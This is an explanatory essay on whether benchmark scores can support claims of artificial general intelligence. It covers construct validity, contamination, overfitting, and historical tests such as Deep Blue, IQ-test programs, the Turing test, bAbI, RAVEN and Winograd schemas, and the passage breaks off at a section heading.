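# Benchmark validity for AGI claims: tests solved by tuning, and consistency across tasks as a limit on the claim

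## What must a benchmark score show before it supports a claim of general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, rather than one specialty such as chess. The term caught on among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they felt their field had drifted towards mastering single tasks and wanted to return to the older goal of broadly capable machines. They never agreed on what would count as reaching it. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while other people want a machine that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*,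 argue that the disagreement is about values rather than technical questions, because calling a behaviour intelligent partly means calling it desirable, and people value different things.

People who argue that a system has reached or nearly reached AGI rely heavily on benchmarks, whichever definition of AGI they prefer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. AGI is a claim about nearly everything, but a benchmark score measures performance on only a few hundred or a few thousand items. How far a score can support that claim depends on how the system earned it, above all on whether it used an ability that carries over to other tasks.

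### How benchmarks work, and how fast they wear out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key.

A system learns from its training set, which for a language model consists of a large share of the public internet plus whatever its developers add to teach particular skills. The test items are supposed to be separate. Since anything on the internet can end up in training, benchmark makers often withhold some items, called a held-out set, from developers entirely. A model also usually takes a test through software called a harness, which supplies its prompts, memory and tools and passes on its actions. The same model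 can score quite differently in two harnesses.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that top scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. By early 2025 leading models exceeded 90% on MMLU, a once-difficult exam across many academic subjects, and the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded with a much harder one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The best model that could take the full exam, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. (Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, scored 13.4%, but only on the questions without images.) Twenty-two months later, on 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Its product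 page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the model's score as 74.2% with tools.

The rise is real, but the first and latest scores are not quite comparable. The organisers tested every question on several leading models and accepted only those the models failed. From over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The low first scores were therefore partly by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. The test setup also differs, since o1 worked without tools. According to a second-hand summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. If tools help Fable 5.2 about as much, they explain only a small part of the rise. A provider's safety rules can also affect the score, even though a refusal reveals little about what a model knows. In independent tests covered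 by DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%.

The exam is not saturated yet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 57.2% in the same Anthropic table, so the scores still separate the leading models. The exam's makers wrote in 2025 that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI or even the ability to do research independently.

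### Four claims behind one number

Someone who cites the 74.2% as evidence of AGI is making four claims, each broader than the one before:

1. The system answered these items correctly.
2. It would do about as well on other items of the same kind, such as new exam questions by other experts.
3. It has the ability the test is named after, here expert-level academic knowledge and reasoning.
4. It has general ability, and would do well at tasks that look nothing like an exam.

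Any of these can be false while all the claims above it are true, so each needs evidence of its own.

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. An aptitude test for pilots is easy to check in principle, by letting the candidates fly and seeing who does well. Tests of anxiety or intelligence have no such direct check. For these cases, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that researchers spell out a theory of the attribute, or construct, and use it to predict which groups should score differently, which other measures should rise and fall with the test, and what should and should not change a person's score. Each prediction that comes true supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. A failed prediction counts against the test or the theory, and it can be hard to tell which. Construct validity is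 the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. On this account, it belongs to an interpretation of the scores, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and worthless for another.

In his 1989 handbook chapter *Validity*, Samuel Messick grouped the ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong into two kinds. A test may leave out part of the construct, as a medical exam does if candidates never examine a patient. Or the scores may depend on something outside the construct, such as wording that gives away the answer. Michael Kane turned validation into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he asked test makers to write out every inference between a person's performance and the final conclusion, state the assumptions behind each one, and focus on the most doubtful. His standard inferences run from the performance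 to a score, from the score to expected results on similar tasks, and then to performance outside the test. The four claims above form an argument of this kind, with one very long inference added at the end.

Two reviews show roughly how often benchmark makers supply the evidence. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each article and found that just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. This percentage is approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers coded twice (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

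In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) review about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the shortcomings of benchmarks. They found these by starting with one influential critique and following its references and the later works that cite it. They sort the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure, gaming and saturation. Because the review covers publications chosen for their criticism of benchmarks, it cannot show how common each fault is, but it is a good catalogue of the kinds of faults that occur.

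### From these items to other items

Even the narrowest claim requires a correct answer key, scoring that recognises a correct answer in an unexpected form, and about the same result on a second run. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier study of 24 prominent benchmarks, four of which had scripts that an outsider could use to reproduce the results.

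A score on these items supports a claim about others of their kind only if the items are a fair sample of that kind and the system has not encountered them before. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items solely from whatever datasets were at hand, while 17.1% used any random sampling. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Because students sit it without calculators, its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on old AIME questions is a poor guide to how it handles the same mathematics with awkward numbers. Humanity's Last Exam is biased towards expert questions that the models of late 2024 got wrong, and a model's success rate on expert questions in general could be a good deal higher than its score.

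The other requirement fails when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added after it. To rule out contamination, evaluators need to compare scores on public items with scores on fresh or held-out ones. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions for this purpose. If a model does much better on the public questions, its developers have probably prepared for them, knowingly or not.

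### From the items to the ability in the title

A system that does equally well on fresh items may still owe its success to something other than the named ability. One image classifier in Eriksson and colleagues' review identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. New X-rays from the same hospitals would not have exposed this, because they would also have included drains. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by over 20%.

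Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, and less closely with scores on tests of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for this pattern by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to formatting, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

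Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with capability benchmarks under other labels, except for summarisation. The researchers also compared benchmarks using individual answers. For each pair, they predicted held-out answers first with one ability estimate per model for both tests, then with a separate estimate for each test. Between knowledge tests and reasoning tests, separate estimates improved the predictions by 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between two reasoning tests, the gain was 0.016, so separating knowledge from reasoning helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another. The method can detect differences where they exist, since the gain was 0.062 between tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones.

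How a test is scored also mattered. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Rankings on BBQ, which developers often report as a measure of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

The labels may still be meaningful. Knowledge and reasoning could be distinct abilities that developers improve at the same time, since newer and larger models tend to be better at both, and Desai and colleagues did not separate out such a common trend. But a benchmark's name is not enough to show that a high score reflects reasoning in particular. The names are also often vague. In Bean and colleagues' review, the makers of 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those benchmarks used a definition that other researchers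 contest.

### From one ability to ability in general

Even if all capability tests rank models alike, Desai and colleagues' result does not show that the tests measure one general ability, which would help the case for AGI. Psychologists have drawn that conclusion about people, whose results on different mental tests tend to correlate, and they call the common factor *g*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat the standard objection that a common cause is possible, but other causal structures would produce the same correlations. For AI, there is also the problem that rankings show only which model is ahead, not how good any of them is. Rankings on exams and on running a small shop could agree perfectly even if every model were excellent at the exams and terrible at running the shop.

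Scientific American quotes Mitchell on a related problem. Bar exams and the SAT were made for people, and a machine that matches a human score on them may not be able to do what a person with that score can do. To the extent that employers can trust such exams, it is because they have long experience with the people who passed them. That experience is evidence that the exams are valid for people. A model may have got its score in a different way, in which case researchers need new evidence that the score reflects the same abilities.

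Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that adding more tests cannot make a benchmark general. Their title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, and finds that the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argued that a benchmark is also finite, and that particular people assemble it from the sources they have, for their own purposes. A pollster can draw a random sample from a register of voters, but there is no register of all tasks, so nobody can show that a selection of tasks represents the whole. Their main targets were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, which researchers had come to treat as measures of general progress in vision and language. They called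 presenting such datasets as general-purpose "ultimately dangerous and deceptive", in a passage quoted by Eriksson and colleagues.

The argument shows only that a test's coverage can't by itself justify a broad conclusion. A finite test, such as a school exam, can still support one if there is some independent reason to think that whatever produced the answers would also work elsewhere. Whether a benchmark score supports a broad conclusion therefore depends on how the system arrived at its answers.

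### Skill and what it cost

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Two programs might play a new board game equally well, even though one has played fifty games and the other has played fifty million, or had the best strategy written into its code by its programmers. A benchmark for the game would give both the same score, though only the first has shown that it can learn a game quickly.

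Skill, in other words, is for sale. With unlimited data, developers can supply so many examples that every test item lies close to one the system has already seen. With unlimited built-in knowledge, they can solve the problem themselves and hand over the solution. Either way, much of the intelligence behind the score was the developers' own. Chollet therefore wants to divide skill by what went into it. Leaving out some weights, his formula is:

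$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\,\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\,\right]$$

Priors are the part of the solution the system had before it started, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the simplest fit to the training examples would not provide. If the examples already contain the whole solution, that share is zero and the system gets no credit, even for a high score.

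Nobody can compute Chollet's formula for a real system, because he defines its terms by the length of the shortest possible computer program, and no general method exists for finding that length. Outsiders who do not know a modern language model's training data cannot even roughly estimate its priors and experience. The formula is more useful as a checklist of what a test maker should hold constant or at least report.

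The amount of practice a system needed matters because every test covers only a small part of what a person can do, and the practice is evidence about the rest. A skill that took vast preparation for one kind of task is a weak reason to expect success on tasks nobody prepared the system for. If someone could check every ability directly, there would be a good case for ignoring practice. Users would hardly care that a system needed a million times as much practice as a person if it could do everything a person can, and some researchers, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, deliberately define AGI by what a system can do and leave out how it does it. Chollet's formula also averages over tasks, which is a separate choice and open to challenge.

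His framework also distinguishes two ways a task can be new. It can be new to the system, meaning that it was not among the examples the system learned from, as with an ordinary held-out set. It can also be new to the developers, so that they could not have built in a method for it, whether by writing code or by choosing the training data. Chollet calls success on tasks of the second kind developer-aware generalisation, and only such success can be credited to the system. The distinction matters because people who have seen a few hundred public examples know what the hidden ones will look like. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI), so that each hidden puzzle would follow a rule its solvers had not met before. But he also had to publish sample puzzles so that anyone could enter, and from then on developers knew what kind of puzzle to prepare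 for.

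## Which tests of intelligence were solved by specialised engineering?

Since the 1950s, researchers have proposed tests that they thought only an intelligent machine could pass. Machines have passed several of them without showing much of the intelligence the researchers had in mind. The machine that succeeded at chess was built for chess, a set of picture puzzles contained clues to its own answers, and a test of common sense became easy once language models were trained on enough text. These failures have different causes, and only some of the causes are flaws in the tests.

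### Chess and Deep Blue

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might tell its opponent that it was bored with the game and would rather discuss poetry.

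IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, but it could only play chess. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and picked the move with the best outcome it could force. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using a 30-processor supercomputer and 480 chips that IBM had designed solely for chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built it, credit the win to the chips, running many of them in parallel, searching some lines of play more deeply than others, a complex scoring function, and a database of grandmaster games.

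Much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. Its designers set out to build in every scoring rule they could find in chess books, plus others for the known weaknesses of chess computers. Murray Campbell recalls in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after Kasparov won the 1996 match, the team doubled the size of the system and put a lot more chess knowledge into the hardware.

Deep Blue was obviously narrow. In Chollet's terms, nearly all of its skill came from priors. The match showed that a program can play world-class chess without general intelligence, which Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter had all doubted. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used a more general method, learning chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. But DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game.

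### A 960-line program takes IQ tests

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged the makers of clever computers to have their machines tested. He and other intelligence researchers would write a unique set of tests for such a computer and give it a real IQ score. He doubted that anyone would accept soon, but Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that somebody had taken up such a challenge eight years earlier, with a far smaller program than Deep Blue.

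*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of Perl. The program searches a question for keywords, such as "next" together with "sequence", to identify the type of question. For a number series, it then tries patterns common in IQ tests, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant or summing the previous two numbers. To find letters that end one word and begin another, it tries every entry in a word list.

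Of the nine kinds of question that Sanghi and Dowe discuss, the program handled only these two. When the program could not process a multiple-choice question with *n* options, such as a picture puzzle, they gave it 1/*n* of a mark, the average score for guessing. They also rewrote most of the questions by hand before typing them in.

Sanghi and Dowe's program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, on which an average person scores about 100. Eight of the tests were by Hans Eysenck, and on those it scored between 95 and 112.5. It scored 108 on a test from A.C.E., 84 on one from Testedich.de, 60 on a Norwegian test and 59 on one from I.Q. Test Labs. If Eysenck's eight tests count as one, the average drops to about 83. Sanghi and Dowe wrote that a program should ideally not be specific to one test, since it would be odd for a person to score over 120 on one and under 50 on another, but their program's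 best and worst scores were 53.5 points apart. The program did well on mathematics and patterns, and badly on language and general knowledge.

Sanghi and Dowe did not insist that their program was intelligent. They thought IQ tests were easy to automate because the examiner reads out a list of questions with known answers and never follows up on a reply. The program probably did not meet Detterman's challenge, because he offered new tests and it took published ones whose question types Sanghi and Dowe had already analysed.

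A 2016 review, condensed in Hernández-Orallo's *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (2017), covers about thirty programs for solving intelligence test problems, going back to the 1960s. It compares how specialised they are and how well they perform relative to people. Some early researchers only wanted to model how people solve such problems, and a narrow program is acceptable for that purpose. A few researchers instead tried general systems. *A computational analysis of general intelligence tests for evaluating cognitive development* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2017) tests a general learning system on IQ-test problems it was not designed to solve.

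### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 as a very broad measure of intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Because the judge can raise almost any subject, Turing expected a machine would need to handle almost all of them. He also forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

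In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human, at a contest that the University of Reading held in London. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test, because a third is more than the 30% error rate in Turing's forecast, though he had not offered that figure as a pass mark. The test was meant to demand wide knowledge, but Goostman's programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with English as a second language, so judges had an excuse for its ignorance, bad grammar and changes of subject.

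Language models have since done much better under a stricter rule. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat with a person and a system side by side for up to five minutes, so a system indistinguishable from a person would be picked as the human half the time. The participants, 126 students at one Californian university and 158 paid online workers, played 1,023 usable games. The study also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the judges.

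| System | Wins against students | Wins against online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of written instructions for the model to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old, leave off full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. This is the same trick as Goostman's, used in a much more capable system. Jones and Bergen had picked the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, and it doubled GPT-4.5's win rate.

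Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result. They argue that developers could train the same behaviour into the model, and that being so easy to redirect is part of what makes language models flexible. They also point out that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in every game it wins. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the judges were just gullible, but a weaker defence of the test, because a model can win on whatever the judges happen to look at, and they mostly did not look at intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned style, such as a typo, and some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness.

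The result also depends on how the organisers run the game. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. They used GPT-4, an older model, so the model may explain the difference as much as the rules do. Organisers can also vary the judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. The paper also found that a model could pass in Finland, in Finnish, although Finnish makes up a small part of such models' training data.

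### The bAbI tasks

In 2015 researchers at Facebook published the bAbI tasks, twenty sets of simple questions about very short stories. In one story, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the system must answer where the football is. Other tasks involve counting, negation, directions or motives. A simulated world generates the stories from a vocabulary of about 150 words, and typically has four characters, six places and three objects.

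In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) claimed that the paper's question-answering tasks were prerequisites for full language understanding. ("AI-complete" problems are those thought to be as hard as building an intelligent machine.) They said that a system that failed a task would probably fail real tasks needing the same kind of reasoning, but that passing them all did not necessarily mean a system was close to full reasoning. They set an admittedly arbitrary pass mark of 95% per task and hoped for systems that would need no more than 1,000 training examples for each.

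Researchers soon built networks with a separate memory for the facts of a story. Earlier designs failed between one and sixteen of the twenty bAbI tasks. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016), published 22 months after the original tasks, introduced the first network to pass all twenty, with a mean error of 0.5%. The Recurrent Entity Network has a handful of memory slots, and ideally each one follows a person or object. When the network reads that Mary picked up the ball, it should update the slots for Mary and for the ball. When it then reads that Mary went to the garden, the ball's slot should change too, because it now contains a trace of Mary. This design closely matches what a bAbI story requires. The network learned from 10,000 examples per task, ten times the number that Weston and colleagues had hoped for, and its designers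 gave it a longer memory for the one task with very long stories. It also did respectably on passages from real children's books.

*Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) tested how much these systems had learned by generating new stories based on twelve of the tasks. The stories combined skills that the original tasks tested separately, such as following an object while also working out whom "he" refers to. The training examples covered every skill, but not every combination. The Recurrent Entity Network fell from 96% to 32%, and a newer network with a specialised memory fell from 99% to 36%. T5, a general language model further trained on the same tasks, fell from 99.5% to 67%. Training on more varied stories raised T5's score to 85%, but it could still say where someone was and then fail to confirm it when asked a yes-or-no question.

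General models did not outperform specialised ones on the original tasks, at least at first. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports that a version of GPT-3 whose only bAbI training was a few examples in its prompt scored 80%, or 86% when the examples included reasoning steps. The score rose to 99.99% when GPT-3 translated the stories into logic and a separate solver found the answers. Judged by the first two scores alone, GPT-3 would rank below a small 2016 network at reading, even though that network could not have summarised a newspaper article.

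### RAVEN and its answer choices

Psychologists have used Raven's Progressive Matrices since the 1930s. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with the last one missing, and the test-taker must work out the pattern to pick the missing piece from several choices. In *RAVEN* (2019), Chi Zhang, Feng Gao and colleagues presented 70,000 computer-generated puzzles of this kind to test whether machines could reason about relations and analogies. People scored 84% and the best network about 60%. Within a year, CoPINet, a network designed for the puzzles, had passed 90%.

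The fault was in the seven wrong answers, each of which the generator made by changing one property of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the others might be a large grey triangle, a small black triangle, a large black square and so on. Most of the choices are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can find the right answer by taking the most common value of each property, without seeing the puzzle.

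Sheng Hu and colleagues showed this in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021). They trained a standard image network on the eight choices without the grid, and it still got over 70% right. They then changed how the generator makes wrong answers so that no value of a property stands out. On the repaired puzzles, called I-RAVEN, the network given only the choices fell to about one in eight correct, the rate for guessing. CoPINet, which was given both the grid and the choices, fell to 46%.

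After the repair, solving the puzzles again required some use of the grid, but later networks built specially for them scored over 90% on I-RAVEN too. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 matrix puzzles that used digits in place of shapes. GPT-3 did as well as college students or better, although nobody had trained it for such puzzles. These puzzles pose the same kind of reasoning problem but are not quite the same test, because a language model can process digits more easily than pictures.

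### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque wanted a replacement for the Turing test that would be easy to mark and hard to game. In 2010 he proposed pairs of sentences modelled on an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in the first sentence and too small in the second. The reader has to say what "it" refers to, and changing that one word changes the answer. People do this easily, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

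The pairing was a safeguard against shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right for one sentence of each pair and wrong for the other, so it will score 50%, the same as guessing. Any other clue that doesn't involve the changed word fails in the same way. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve from words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast".

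Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell what happened next. Several of them had helped to create or run the challenge. At its only contest, in 2016, the organisers used a related set of pronoun problems and the best of six programs scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. Progress on the standard set of 273 sentences was then very quick:

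| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model trained for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, no extra training | 70.7% |
| 2019 (May) | BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 (November) | RoBERTa, trained further on 40,000 similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no extra training | 88.3% |

For comparison, people scored 92% in a study of 143 of the schemas.

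Some of this success came from faults in the items. Kocijan and colleagues cite a finding that word association alone is enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. A model can pick the roof simply because people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for such clues and for lenient scoring, the scores of specially trained models dropped significantly. The schemas had also been online for years, and GPT-3's developers found 132 of them in its training data, though in a different format. They reported that its score of 88.3% was only 2.6% lower on the items they had not flagged, so contamination explains little of that score.

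Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They write that they were wrong to assume that because people use common sense to resolve the pronouns in its sentences, a machine must do so too. They note that models of the time often could not identify the correct explanation for their own correct answers. The sentences also covered little of what people know. Only one involved reasoning about what someone believes about someone else's beliefs, and hardly any concerned crafts or farming.

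WinoGrande, a larger successor, was solved the same way. By 2021 a system trained on it and on related tests scored 91.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score as 87.5% with five examples in its prompt. The report claims that, in general, GPT-4 considerably outperforms earlier systems, including many with "benchmark-specific crafting". On WinoGrande it scored slightly below such a system, though it wasn't built for the test.

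### Does the test fail, or the claim?

Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine can win at chess without general intelligence. It and other special-purpose machines are counterexamples to the claim that only a generally intelligent system could do well on the tests they were built for. Chess still measures skill at chess, and these tests may remain useful for people and for systems that nobody prepared for them.

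The RAVEN test itself was flawed. A score on the original puzzles was poor evidence of reasoning even if a system's developers had acted in good faith, because training would have rewarded the system for finding the shortcut. The flaw made all earlier results unreliable, and researchers had to rerun their systems on the repaired version, I-RAVEN. But a flaw of this kind is not evidence of whether a given system can reason. CoPINet scored 46% on I-RAVEN, well above chance, so it had presumably learned something about the puzzles as well as the shortcut.

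A score achieved by a general method is harder to interpret. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text of every kind, and the model learned to resolve the pronouns in Winograd schemas along with many other abilities. Its score therefore reflected something that carries over to other tasks. But the score didn't show common sense as reliable as a person's, because resolving pronouns is weaker evidence of common sense than Levesque had thought. Dismissing the result as a trick would still have been wrong, since training on large amounts of text became the basis of today's general models.

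Several of the tests had more than one weakness. Some of Winograd's sentences were flawed, a model trained on similar sentences set the 2019 record, and GPT-3 came close to that record without such training. RAVEN had a flaw, but specialised models still solved the puzzles after it was removed. A program written for the Turing test passed it first, and a general model given a script for the test passed it later. It therefore makes little sense to call any of these tests permanently sound or discredited.

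### Are the critics moving the goalposts?

Defenders of AI often object to histories like this one. They say that whenever a machine does something people had taken as a sign of intelligence, critics decide that it never required intelligence. This habit is called the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler described it in the 1970s by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If critics can always redefine the target, no result could count in a machine's favour.

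Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter had all tied chess to general intelligence, but few people did so after 1997. The standard clearly changed, and for a good reason. Deep Blue played chess at champion level but couldn't do much else, which showed that champion-level chess doesn't require general intelligence.

Sceptics criticised the Winograd challenge well before any system succeeded at it. Hofstadter, by now much warier, wrote to Ernest Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would draw clever engineers into finding tricks for "this very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem". Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that reached 72.5%. Kocijan and colleagues say that the early sceptics were all correct, which gives Hofstadter slightly too much credit,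 since he expected tricks aimed at the challenge and GPT-3 had none. Weston and colleagues likewise included their caveats about bAbI in the paper that introduced it, so none of these critics changed their standards after a system passed the test.

The complaint has more force against critics who treat general models like Deep Blue. Deep Blue could be dismissed as built only for chess, but that objection doesn't apply to a model that passes a test nobody built it for. After the Winograd challenge fell, Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tasks, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. These were demanding in 2022, but general models now do both every day. A critic who thought they were the right tasks should count this as real progress towards general ability. Someone who wants a further test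 can still ask for one, but should say beforehand what a pass would leave unproven, as the bAbI paper did.

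## When is a test solved by tuning rather than by ability?

When developers prepare a model for a test, they usually do something between giving it the answers and teaching it the subject. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting is preparation for the exact items used to score the system. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for one kind of test, and it raises scores on new items of that kind but on little else. Testing on new items exposes only task-specific overfitting, so domain-specific overfitting does more damage to claims of generality.

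### Memorised items

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes, but the original programmers' fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment to check whether models had memorized them. GPT-5 was given the solutions and prompted three other models for up to 15 turns per task, while another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. All three had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a snippet of the task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

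GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't specified in the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history.

A memorised answer is not evidence that a system can solve other items of the same kind, so a score earned by memorisation does not show ability. The audit does not show, however, how many points memorisation added to the score. To measure that, evaluators need new items that closely match the old ones.

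Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for an earlier generation of models. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the public GSM8K set in number of steps and size of answers. Annotators who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Other annotators, working under a time limit, solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. A model that did clearly worse on GSM1k probably did so because it had seen GSM8K or close copies of it.

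The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests partial memorisation. Even so, the overfit models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

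Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for its largest model alone, so they think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if some test items have leaked. *The Contamination Paradox* offers a related explanation for why some leaks matter a lot and others hardly at all. A model memorises a test set if it has the capacity to store it and if doing so noticeably reduces its training error. A leak is therefore a reason to check a score, but not proof that the score is inflated.

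### Reworded items

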